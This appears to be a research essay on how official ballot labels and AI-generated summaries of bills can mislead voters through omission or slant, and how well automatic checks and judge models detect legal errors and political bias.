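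Proposition 58 won with about 74% of the vote, which suggests that many voters relied on the label. The official voter guide mentioned the repeal, but the measure's supporters raised $5.7 million and its opponents raised nothing, so few people would have heard about the repeal from a campaign.

The 38-point gap in September doesn't measure only the effect of omitting the repeal, because the alternative description also said that pupils could take some classes in their native language throughout high school and dropped the label's assurances about learning English. Still, the label shows how a summary can mislead without loaded words or false statements. A writer who compared the measure with existing law would have found the repeal immediately.

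An earlier poll by Citrin and colleagues suggests that even when readers see arguments from both sides, the choice of arguments can affect support. All 2,056 participants learned about the proposed repeal and read one argument for it and one against. Among participants whose argument against repeal was about preserving a common American culture, support was 20.5% when the argument in favour was about pupils keeping their own culture, and 33.5% when it was about the value of languages in a global economy. A chatbot that gave each side one sentence would look balanced in both cases, but its choice of sentence could change support by 13 points.

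### A mistake in Fresno County

A county's mistake in 2010 let researchers study how wording affects votes on a real ballot, which surveys can't show. Before the election, a court ordered changes to the wording for two California measures. Fresno County failed to make the changes, so its voters saw the old wording while the rest of the state saw the new one.

Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, used the mistake as a natural experiment. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about state and local tax revenue. It had no statistically significant effect on the vote on Proposition 23, which would have overturned California's global-warming law and drew a vigorous campaign.

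This fits Burnett and Kogan's finding that endorsements weaken the effect of a label. But Fresno's voters were not a random sample of Californians, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the wording from the county's politics. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a small effect.

Even this kind of evidence is rare. Burnett says in The Daily Signal's *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* that nobody can know whether wording changed a particular result without running the election twice, though it is reasonable to suspect so if the vote was close. Polls on Proposition 39 couldn't show this either unless pollsters assigned the wording at random. If one poll used the circulating title and a later one used the certified title, any change might come from the campaign in between or from different people answering.

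### Hard wording and skipped questions

Wording can also affect whether people vote on a measure at all. Voters often complete the top of a ballot and leave the measures blank, which political scientists call roll-off. *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off* (Reilly and Richey, 2011) scored 1,211 statewide ballot questions from 1997 to 2007 with the Flesch-Kincaid readability formula and found that voters skipped harder-to-read questions more often, after controlling for other known causes.

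In Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* (2026), state averages range from 9 years of schooling in Oklahoma to 28 in New Mexico, with California at 13. The average across all questions is about 17. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Are Your State's Ballots Difficult to Understand?* (2011) puts the average American reading level at eighth grade. Ballots don't seem to have become much easier since then. Ballotpedia (2025) reports an average of 19 for measures in 2023 and 16 in 2024, followed by another rise in 2025.

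The highest scores come mainly from very long sentences. One Colorado question scored 95, a score that a text averaging 1.8 syllables a word would reach only with a single sentence of about 230 words. In August 2026, Colorado officials certified Initiative 234, a ballot measure that would limit ballot questions to an eighth-grade reading level (Ballotpedia, 2026).

Reilly and Richey's data cover states, not individual voters, so Good Authority points out that they can't show whether the people who skip hard questions have less education or speak English as a second language. Elmendorf and Spencer cite work by Michael Binder, one of the Fresno researchers, in which the expected link between confusion and skipping disappeared when he looked at individuals.

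Binder's results suggest that confused people may vote anyway, and vote against what they want. Across 22 measures, the share of voters who admitted being confused ranged from 18% to more than half. For seven measures, he also asked people what policy they wanted and compared their answers with their votes. Confused voters went against their own preferences 5 to 15 percentage points more often than other voters did. These mistakes roughly cancelled out on five measures but favoured a yes vote on the other two. Binder didn't test whether clearer labels would have helped, though it seems likely.

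### Whether readers notice slant

Slant would be less dangerous if readers could recognise it and allow for it. Elmendorf and Spencer came close to testing whether they can, in a study of 332 students from California and Utah using 90 real California ballot labels from 1974 to 2010. The students first read the Legislative Analyst's account of a measure, which the researchers described as the work of a neutral expert. They then read the label, without knowing who had written it, and looked for several kinds of bias.

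Participants found bias in 74% of 996 ratings. Their most common complaint was selective information, at 57%, followed by prejudicial language at 35% and argument at 33%. Readers who suspect three labels in four can't easily tell which ones to discount, but the researchers think their instructions encouraged suspicion by warning that the label might not come from a neutral person.

Students' own opinions affected some of these judgements. Those who would vote for a measure were about 11 points less likely to say that its label selected information unfairly, but there was no clear difference for prejudicial language or argument. People therefore seem more likely to agree about loaded words than about omissions, although an omission may have the larger effect on votes. The students could also compare the label with a full account of the measure, which gave them a much better chance of noticing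 omissions than someone who reads only a summary.

The study mainly tested whether attorneys general slant labels to help their parties. The students' ratings showed no reliable sign of this, but they were too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The labels' reading difficulty gave only limited evidence of it. In close contests, Republican attorneys general wrote labels that were harder to read for very conservative measures than for centrist ones. The researchers had expected the same pattern for very liberal measures but didn't find it. Overall, labels by Democrats were slightly harder to read.

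### Framing changes in model summaries

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change the tone of what they summarise. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in about 22% of cases.

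Very few of these changes turned praise into criticism or the reverse. In the news interviews, most were from negative to neutral or from neutral to negative. The summaries also resembled the beginning of the source more than its middle, by a margin large enough to count as bias in about 6% of cases. That could matter for a bill that opens with its sponsors' reasons for it.

The 22% measures changes in tone and doesn't show how often readers change their minds. Alessa and colleagues assume that a change in tone affects readers, based on earlier psychology experiments in which people chose differently when the same options were worded differently. The ballot studies make that assumption reasonable, but they also suggest that the effect depends on what else readers know. All four models were small or old even in 2025. Operative legal text also has little emotional tone to lose, so the figure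 probably applies more to summaries of campaign arguments than to summaries of statutes.

### What voters learned from BallotBot

In October 2024, during the election campaign, Ash and colleagues tested BallotBot, the chatbot that could answer only from California's official voter guide, in an experiment with 1,463 California voters. They assigned each voter to one of three measures: a higher minimum wage, more local power over rents, or tougher penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half used BallotBot and half used a digital copy of the guide. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024.

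Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with their source open and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide's section on the measure. The other three were in-depth and required reading further. A week later, most participants took another quiz without either source. After the election, 913 of them reported whether and how they had voted.

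| Outcome | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to basic questions | 82% | 81% |
| Correct answers to in-depth questions | 76% | 89% |
| Very sure of a wrong answer to an in-depth question | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answers a week later, with no source | 66% | 66% |
| Voted on the assigned measure | 85% | 84% |

The gain on in-depth questions was 13.7 points, or 18%. BallotBot users answered these questions about seven seconds faster, but were slower on the basic ones. Many used the chatbot as a search tool. Roughly a third of all their queries, about 2,400, were questions pasted from the survey. This may help explain why they found more answers but didn't remember more a week later.

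The fall in overconfidence may not mean that BallotBot users became better judges of their own knowledge. Wrong answers to in-depth questions fell by more than half, and the measure of overconfidence fell by about the same proportion, while average confidence barely changed. The measure may have fallen only because users gave fewer wrong answers.

The chatbot did make people more curious. Before using either source, participants wrote down questions that mattered to their vote. BallotBot users later spent 80% longer looking for the answers, although they were no more likely to find them. About 12% of them also looked up one of the other measures afterwards, compared with about 7% of the other group.

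Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on how people voted, but the study was too small to rule one out. BallotBot users were 1 point more likely to vote yes on the minimum wage measure and 9 points more likely on each of the measures on rents and criminal penalties. Each estimate rests on fewer than 270 voters and could easily be off by 11 to 13 points. A rough pooled estimate is an increase of about 6 points, with a plausible range from a 1-point fall to a 13-point rise. If the increase is real, it doesn't look partisan, because rent control appeals mainly to the left and tougher sentencing mainly to the right.

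A current model would probably leave fewer questions unanswered than BallotBot, which gave no answer to about 11% of queries. It might also be more persuasive, so the unclear 2024 result on votes offers little reassurance. BallotBot also had a carefully prepared source that included both campaigns' arguments, which a model summarising a new bill from its text alone would lack.

The experiment compared a chatbot with a document, so it can't show what a slanted summary would do. Pollsters already use a suitable design. In September 2016, the Franklin & Marshall College Poll randomly gave Pennsylvanians one of three versions of a ballot question, including one in everyday language. Researchers could randomly give participants one of two accurate summaries written by a model, one leaning toward each side, and also show half of them the campaigns' endorsements. They could also ask participants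 what they thought the measure would do, to distinguish a change of opinion from a misunderstanding.

### How large a slant would have to be

Everyone who votes on a measure can see its official label, but only some voters read a model's summary. The effect on the result depends on both the size of that group and how far its members move:

change in the result = share of voters who rely on the summary × change in support among them

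Stanford Impact Labs estimated that 10 to 15 percent of American adults use chatbots to learn about elections. The table uses the 15 percent figure and the effects from the ballot experiments.

| Effect on readers | Change if every voter reads the text | Change if 15% do |
|---|---|---|
| Different label, with endorsements | 4 points | 0.6 points |
| Different label, without endorsements | 8 points | 1.2 points |
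| Proposition 58 with the repeal and arguments, October | 23 points | 3.5 points |
| Proposition 58 with the repeal only, September | 38 points | 5.7 points |

The last column is closer to a worst case than a forecast. It assumes that all the chatbots lean the same way on a measure, but in the audits of news summaries the direction varied between models. Chatbot users will also see the official label when they vote, and some will have heard from the campaigns.

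Even so, some contests are close enough for small effects to matter. Ash and colleagues list the results of ten California measures from 2024. Two, on the minimum wage and campaign finance, finished within two points of 50%, and a third finished within four. Slanted wording in chatbots' summaries could plausibly decide only the closest of these contests. An omission as important as the one in Proposition 58's label could matter in more of them if most chatbots made it. Chatbots could also offset such an omission by telling voters about a repeal that the official label left out.

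In the partial count after the election, 60% of voters had rejected Proposition 39, so its title could have changed the result only by lowering support by more than ten points. Burnett and Kogan found a smaller effect than that even without endorsements, and voters had heard a good deal about the measure by November. The title probably didn't decide the outcome, though it may have widened the margin.

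For most readers, then, the risk is greatest when a summary covers something nobody is campaigning about, which is true of most bills. A legislator voting on a famous bill hears from party leaders, staff and lobbyists, who provide the kind of information that endorsements gave people in the experiments. On a minor bill, a model's summary may be all that anyone in the office reads. The experiments tested ordinary adults, so the size of the effect on legislators is a guess. But a legislature has far fewer voters than a state, so a summary that misled a few members could change a close vote.

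## How well automatic checks find legal errors and slant

A service that summarises every bill in its database can't pay a lawyer to read each summary, so it would need an automatic check. Researchers have built several kinds, but some of the most widely used give nearly the same result when a summary states the opposite of the law. None can reliably find an error that depends on a provision missing from the summary's source text. Checks for slant are less developed.

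### Similarity scores

The simplest checks measure how similar two texts are. One of them, token Jaccard, divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Like ROUGE, it can score a legal error above an accurate paraphrase. Replacing "shall" with "may" in the invented deposit bill leaves 21 of 23 words shared, a score of 0.91, while the accurate 20-word summary shares 11 of 28 and scores 0.39.

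Embedding similarity gives credit for paraphrases. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, matching each word with the closest one in the other text, so "landlord" and "lessor" count as near matches. Unfortunately, "shall" and "may" can too, because they appear in the same kinds of sentence.

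### Entailment checks

In an entailment check, a model reads a source and a statement together and estimates how likely the source is to support the statement, contradict it or do neither. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) applies the equivalent labels "supported", "refuted" and "not found" to more than 3,000 single claims based on recent appeal-court opinions.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) describes the extra steps needed to check summaries of long documents. For each sentence of the summary, a program finds the most similar source passages and scores the sentence against each one. It keeps the best score for each sentence, and the average of these is the summary's score.

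Both of those scoring rules can hide a legal error. If a statute states a general rule in one section and its exception in another, a sentence that gives only the general rule will match the first section and keep that high score. One false sentence among ten lowers the average by a tenth at most.

Testing whether the bill supports the summary should catch invented content, but it can miss a lost duty. If the bill says a landlord "shall" return a deposit and the summary says "may", the summary passes, because in strict logic anyone who must return a deposit is also allowed to. The reverse test, whether the summary supports the bill, exposes that change and should also catch omissions, but any 100-word summary of a long measure would fail it.

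These checks also raise false alarms. Mujahid and colleagues tested six automatic metrics, including entailment checks, on summaries that GPT-4o had reworded without changing the meaning. The scores should have stayed the same. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, one metric's scores fell after nearly every kind of rewording, including simplification, so a service that writes plain-language summaries can't use it. Another metric, MiniCheck, was much steadier but did poorly on rewordings that used an equivalent negative, such as "must not keep" for "must return".

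### Question-answering checks

In one version of a question-answering check, a model writes questions about the source and another model tries to answer them from the summary. If the answers match those in the source, the summary has kept that information.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an automatic check by Xu and Ashley for summaries of court cases. It compares answers drawn from the model's summary with answers drawn from a human-written one, so it can miss an error that appears in both.

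The result depends heavily on the questions. "How long does a landlord have to return a deposit?" has the same answer, "30 days", in both the deposit bill and the faulty summary that drops the exception. "Does the deadline change if the landlord has served notice of damage?" would expose the omission. Some methods generate questions from the summary instead of the source, so the questions are unlikely to cover anything the summary leaves out.

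### Judge models with an error list

A judge model can follow instructions closer to a lawyer's own method. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer to a question about a contract. The lawyers described splitting it into single assertions, then checking whether each was right and relevant and whether anything important was missing. In LeMAJ a model does the same, labelling each assertion correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adding any missing ones. Two of the resulting scores are:

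correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

completeness = correct ÷ (correct + missing)

Suppose a judge marks the 30-day rule in the deposit summary as correct and the exception as missing. The summary would score 100% for correctness and 50% for completeness, so a service that checked only correctness would publish it.

LeMAJ's relevance scores, which also cover omissions, correlated with lawyers' scores at about 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. That is modest, but the best word-overlap or embedding measure reached only 0.25, and general-purpose judge prompts did little better than chance.

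Other legal tests of judge models are discouraging. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts. Some flaws contradicted another clause, and others contradicted outside law. On one set of commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught at least 90% of every type of flaw, but only about half of its flags were correct. A program that flagged everything would have done about as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades for AI answers to a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the examiners' grades. These models are now old, and current ones may be much better.

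### JUDGEBERT and the law students' ratings

Researchers can train a small model to predict experts' ratings instead of writing rules for an AI judge. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) did this for French-language insurance contracts. The researchers first built FrJUDGE, a collection of 297 hard-to-read passages, mostly a sentence or two long, from standard home and car insurance forms used in Quebec. GPT-4 Turbo simplified each passage, and five law students rated how well the simplified version kept the original's legal meaning.

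The researchers defined legal meaning as how well a text conveys legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. Replacing a word with an everyday synonym can misrepresent the law. In Quebec law a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile", so swapping the words could change what a policy covers.

The students rated each simplification from 1 to 10. They first chose a band of 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for somewhat imprecise, or 1 for plainly wrong. They then subtracted a point from the band's top score for each error, which could be a hallucination, an omission, an inconsistent use of terms or a mismatch with the source. The choice of band therefore mattered more than the number of errors. If a simplification's only error was turning a duty into an option, a student who chose the top band would have given it 9, while one who chose the middle band would have given it 5.

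Two students gave the same passage the same score only 26% of the time. Gaurab Baral later reanalysed the ratings and found that three students gave an average score of 7.6 and the other two gave an average of 4.3. On 63% of passages, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart.

JUDGEBERT learned to predict the average of the five scores. On passages held back from training, its predictions correlated at 0.74 with that average, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore and −0.05 for QuestEval, a question-answering check. Most of the other metrics used English models on French text, as Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison favored JUDGEBERT.

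The researchers also ran two sanity checks. A good metric should give 100% to a sentence paired with itself and 0% to two unrelated sentences. JUDGEBERT failed both checks until the researchers added such pairs to its training data. The retrained version passed, and its correlation rose to 0.97 on a test set that included such pairs. But these pairs are easy to score, and BERTScore reached 0.94 on the same test set.

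More seriously, Baral found that the difference in length between the original and the simplification predicted the ratings themselves with a correlation of 0.64, better than any French-capable similarity or entailment metric in the reanalysis. The students had deducted points for omissions, which make a text shorter. JUDGEBERT may therefore have learned partly to measure shortening, which would make it unreliable for ballot summaries, because they are all far shorter than the measures they describe.

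The students also saw each passage without the rest of the contract. In one passage, part of an exclusion no longer applied "under the following conditions". The simplification changed this to "under certain conditions", so readers would no longer know where to find the conditions.

### LexFlip

Baral (2026) set out in *LEXFLIP* to fix a flaw in the two sanity checks. An unrelated sentence differs in both wording and legal meaning, so a program that only counts shared words can pass both checks. To show whether a metric responds to legal meaning or to wording, a test has to change one and keep the other nearly fixed.

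LexFlip takes sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and road safety, and makes one small edit to each that changes its legal force or effect. The most common edit replaces "doit" (must) with "peut" (may), or the reverse. Others swap the insurer and the insured, remove a negative, multiply an amount by ten, or change "all" to "some" or "before" to "after". Baral filtered out edits that produced bad grammar, because a metric might have reacted to the grammar instead of the changed meaning. The 373 edited sentences have an average word overlap of 0.93 with the originals.

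Each metric then scores the original sentence against itself, against the edited version and against an unrelated sentence:

margin = (identical − edited) ÷ (identical − unrelated)

A margin near 0 means that the metric rates the altered law as almost the same as the original, while a margin of 1 means that it rates the two as unrelated. For one version of BERTScore, the margin is (1.000 − 0.982) ÷ (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.022.

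| Check | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Judge model with an error list | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Shared words (token Jaccard) | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Seven embedding metrics, including BERTScore | 1.000 | 0.972 to 0.983 | 0.193 to 0.393 | 0.022 to 0.039 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

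The embedding metrics scored the original above the edited version every time, but the gap was so small that a faithful paraphrase would probably have lowered the score more. The two-way entailment check did far better, although it would have failed the usual sanity check because its average score for a sentence paired with itself was only 0.78.

The DeepSeek judge model used the law students' scale and gave the altered sentences an average of 6.7 out of 10, largely because the scale counts a reversal of the law as one error. A plain instruction that left out the error types raised the margin to 0.69. An error list helps a reviewer see what went wrong, but the number of errors is a poor measure of how serious they are.

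The same judge also scored opposite errors unevenly, giving an average of 4.7 when a duty became an option and 8.0 when an option became a duty. Both are legal errors, and presenting an option as a duty could cost people money.

Baral warns that the entailment result may overstate how well these models find legal errors. Entailment models train on many sentence pairs in which one sentence adds a negative or swaps "all" for "some", so they may detect that kind of edit rather than its legal effect. LexFlip also has no control group of harmless paraphrases, and the false alarms that Mujahid and colleagues found suggest that it needs one. JUDGEBERT isn't among the 13 metrics in the results.

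### The checks on the deposit bill

The table applies the four kinds of check to the deposit bill's summaries, with only the bill as the source. The overlap scores are calculated by hand. The other columns show what each check should report if it works as designed. The question-answering column also assumes that somebody has asked the right questions.

| Summary | Word overlap | Does the bill support it? | Question-answering | Judge with an error list |
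|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.39 | False alarm over "90 days" | Can't confirm "90 days" | Likely false alarm over "90 days" |
| Changed legal force | 0.91 | May miss it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Dropped exception | 0.46 | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Missed cross-reference | 0.48 | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Overgeneralisation | 0.33 | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
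| Slant towards tenants | 0.03 | Passes it | Notes the missing deadline | Notes the missing deadline |
| Slant towards landlords | 0.07 | Passes it | Notes the missing deadline | Notes the missing deadline |

On word overlap, three of the four summaries with legal errors score higher than the accurate one.

Checks against the bill don't catch the missed cross-reference because the bill doesn't contain the answer. According to the faulty summary, a landlord who has served notice of damage has no deadline. A lenient check would accept this, since the bill sets no deadline for that case. A strict check would label the claim "not found", but it would have to give the same label to the correct claim that the landlord has 90 days. A reviewer who deleted everything with that label would remove both claims.

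Having the model write the summary several times and checking for disagreement doesn't solve this either. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that models often repeated the same false answer. The share of false answers with no disagreement in meaning ranged from 39% on one test to 99% on another. A model that has never seen section 12 could easily make the same wrong guess in every summary.

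### Supplying the surrounding law

The problem is easy once a check has section 12 as well as the bill, because the section supports "90 days" and contradicts "no deadline". The hard part is knowing that the check needs section 12.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested how AI models answer legal questions when a linked provision is missing. They wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety law, each of which needed two provisions to answer. For example, one question depends on a building's "floor area", which the fire rules leave a separate building decree to define. With both provisions, five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. With only the first, the correct choice was "cannot be answered", which GPT-4o chose 72% of the time and the other four models only 43% to 54%. Extra training on legal texts made two of the models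 worse at recognising the gap. An AI judge given only the bill might therefore give a confident verdict when it should report that something is missing.

A program can find many linked provisions by following citations. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system for the Japanese Civil Code that adds every article cited by the articles it has found. This typically turns 10 articles into 11 to 17. Chae and colleagues used citations to reorder search results. The share of relevant provisions in the top ten rose from 49% to 53% with one search model and by one percentage point with another.

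A checker that follows citations from the deposit bill would find section 12, but it would have missed the capital gains rule in the Massachusetts tax case. It therefore also needs a reverse index that lists every provision relying on the one being amended. Even with that index, it would still miss doctrines that no text cites.

### Paired tests for slant

Detecting slant requires other methods, such as a paired test in which a model summarizes the same bill under a Democratic sponsor's name and under a Republican's. Suppose the model writes 20 summaries of the deposit bill under each name. If 14 of the summaries with the Democrat's name mention the existing 90-day deadline and only 6 with the Republican's do, the difference is probably not due to chance.

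Another version swaps the side that benefits. The mirror image of the deposit bill might read:

> A tenant shall pay a landlord's repair bill within 30 days after the tenancy ends, unless the tenant has served notice of dispute under section 12.

A model that described the first bill as protecting renters and the second as imposing a deadline on renters would favor renters both times. This test is less controlled than swapping a name, because returning a deposit and paying for repairs are different actions.

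Differences in tone are harder to count, so researchers often use a judge model. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests how models treat countries in international conflicts by swapping the countries' names. A judge model scores each pair of answers from 0 to 3 on five kinds of bias, supports each score with quotations and identifies the favoured country. Because the judge might itself be biased, the researchers hid the countries' names in some pairs and had two people independently rate 50 pairs. Hiding the names changed the scores only slightly. A test of bill summaries could hide the parties' names in the same way.

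Paired tests detect only unequal treatment, so they miss slant that a model applies equally. For example, a model that described every housing bill as a burden on property owners would pass a test that changes only the bill's sponsor.

### Readers from opposed camps

Supporters and opponents of a bill could also rate the same summary for fairness. Both groups are needed because people's opinions affect their ratings, as Elmendorf and Spencer found with ballot labels.

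Averaging the ratings can hide disagreement between groups. If landlords gave a summary 9 out of 10 and tenants gave it 3, the average would be 6, the same as for a summary that both groups rated 6. Using the lower group's score instead would separate the two summaries, at 3 and 6. But a vague summary such as "The bill concerns rental deposits" would also score well because it would offend nobody, so a summary should have to pass a test of completeness too.

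No published study appears to have rated bill summaries this way. In the closest work, *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), models summarised Swiss court cases for different readers, such as a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. Three people with legal training read nine summaries of each of ten cases and judged whether each summary favoured one side. Because these raters were experts rather than partisans, the study can't show whether people on opposing sides would agree.

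### Mapping the arguments in a debate

A summary of a parliamentary debate can favour one side by leaving out the other's arguments. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, developed a way to measure this. A model identifies the arguments in both the debate and the summary, and classifies each as supporting or attacking a provision or another argument. The researchers can then compare each provision's net support in the two texts.

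Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and each argument in the examples starts with 0.2. Two arguments with strengths *a* and *b* on the same side combine to *a* + *b* − *ab*, so further arguments add less and less. With a starting value of 0.5, the provision's strength is then:

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined attack)

A debate on the deposit bill might have one argument in favour, that tenants wait too long for their money, and two against, that repair quotes take time and that small landlords lack cash. If each argument has a strength of 0.2, the two objections combine to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36. The bill's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.36) = 0.42, a slight net opposition. If a summary left out both objections, the strength would rise to 0.60, even though every sentence in the summary could be accurate.

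The researchers applied this to summaries of two European Parliament debates by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The summaries kept the direction of the balance, for or against, on only 19% to 53% of provisions, yet their BERTScores were nearly the same, at 0.82 to 0.84. A provision calling for continued work on better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's, which had kept three supporting arguments and only one attack.

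That example also shows why the 19% to 53% figure looks worse than it is. Sonnet's small change from 0.47 to 0.54 counted as a failure, just as Haiku's large one did, because it crossed the midpoint. Under a stricter measure, the strength must stay within 0.1 of the original. Sonnet met this standard for 40% and 52% of provisions in the two debates, and Haiku for none and 30%.

The maps are uncertain. Haiku, which drew them, matched human labels for the links between arguments only 68% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with each other on 77%. Some links in the example look doubtful. For instance, one argument marked as supporting better regulation is only a remark that isolation is not an option for Europe.

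This method suits summaries of hearings, floor debates and the campaign arguments in a voter guide. It is less useful for summaries of operative text, which contains provisions but few arguments. It also measures faithfulness to the debate, not neutrality. If opponents made most of the arguments, a faithful summary would consist mostly of opposing arguments.

### Judges that share mistakes and leanings

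Many of these methods rely on a judge model, which may misread a law in the same way as the model that summarised it. If both take "unless" to mean the landlord has no deadline, the judge will approve the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and warns that judges may favour models similar to themselves.

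Adding judges helps less than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

independent judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The researchers made ten judges by prompting each of five small open models in two ways. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

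The strong judges are still the better choice. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than the vote of a larger mixed panel whose errors were more independent. But unanimous approval from three leading models is much weaker evidence than approval from three lawyers working separately. The judges in this study compared general chatbot answers, so the figures may differ for legal summaries.

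A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and both kinds tended to get the same items wrong, possibly because both read scope and negation too literally. That would be a serious weakness with statutes, but the researchers couldn't separate this explanation from others.

AI judges may also have political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three models, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, score a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning one and a balanced one, with positive scores meaning left. The average scores were 50, −62 and 16, which clearly separated left from right but put the balanced answer somewhat to the left. With only one balanced answer in the test, the answer itself may have leaned left, rather than the judges. The three judges gave similar scores, but they would also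 do so if they shared a bias.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared three judge models' ratings of political lean with those of three volunteers on 100 model answers. The two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.63. That is high enough to compare models over many answers, but too low to decide whether a single summary is slanted.

Two precautions should make a judge's verdict on slant easier to interpret. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used judges chosen partly for their different leanings and defined neutrality in the prompt, then repeated part of the test without the definition to see whether it had affected the results. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers. For bills, that set should include summaries that lawyers have checked against existing law, some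 with errors like the missed cross-reference, which a judge that sees only the bill can't confirm or rule out.

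## Whether training can make summaries more accurate and more neutral

Developers can also use any check that scores summaries to help train the model that writes them. They score many of the model's summaries, then adjust the model so that it more often writes the kinds that scored well. Good training would improve every summary the model writes afterwards, whereas a check catches faults in one summary at a time. But the model also learns whatever the score rewards by mistake, so the results depend heavily on how developers define a good summary.

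### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced, on 29 October 2026, a new version of the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The new version is built around five values that include honesty and respect for human agency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. A summary of Proposition 39 would be a difficult case for a model, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what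 to do in difficult cases.

The older version, which OpenAI (2025) published in October, has detailed rules on objectivity. A model must not steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing a source, and give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted it is and how strong the evidence for it is. These rules cover most of the ways a summary can be slanted. A separate rule lets a model summarise sensitive text that a user supplies, as long as the model adds no forbidden content of its own, but the rule gives no guidance on which parts of a long bill to keep.

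In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, to be accurate and comprehensive, and to describe each side's views in words that side would accept. These instructions are part of the system prompt, the text Claude receives before every conversation in Anthropic's own app. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow them, so a bill-tracking service would need to write its own.

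In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memo on unbiased AI. It requires federal agencies' contracts to buy language models to include two principles from a July 2025 executive order, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The memo sets no pass mark. It applies only to executive agencies, so it does not cover the Congressional Research Service or the state officials who write ballot titles.

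### How the companies score their models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- giving political opinions as the model's own
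- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' neutrality more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. That estimate covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. The test excluded web search, which a chatbot would probably need to summarize a new ballot measure.

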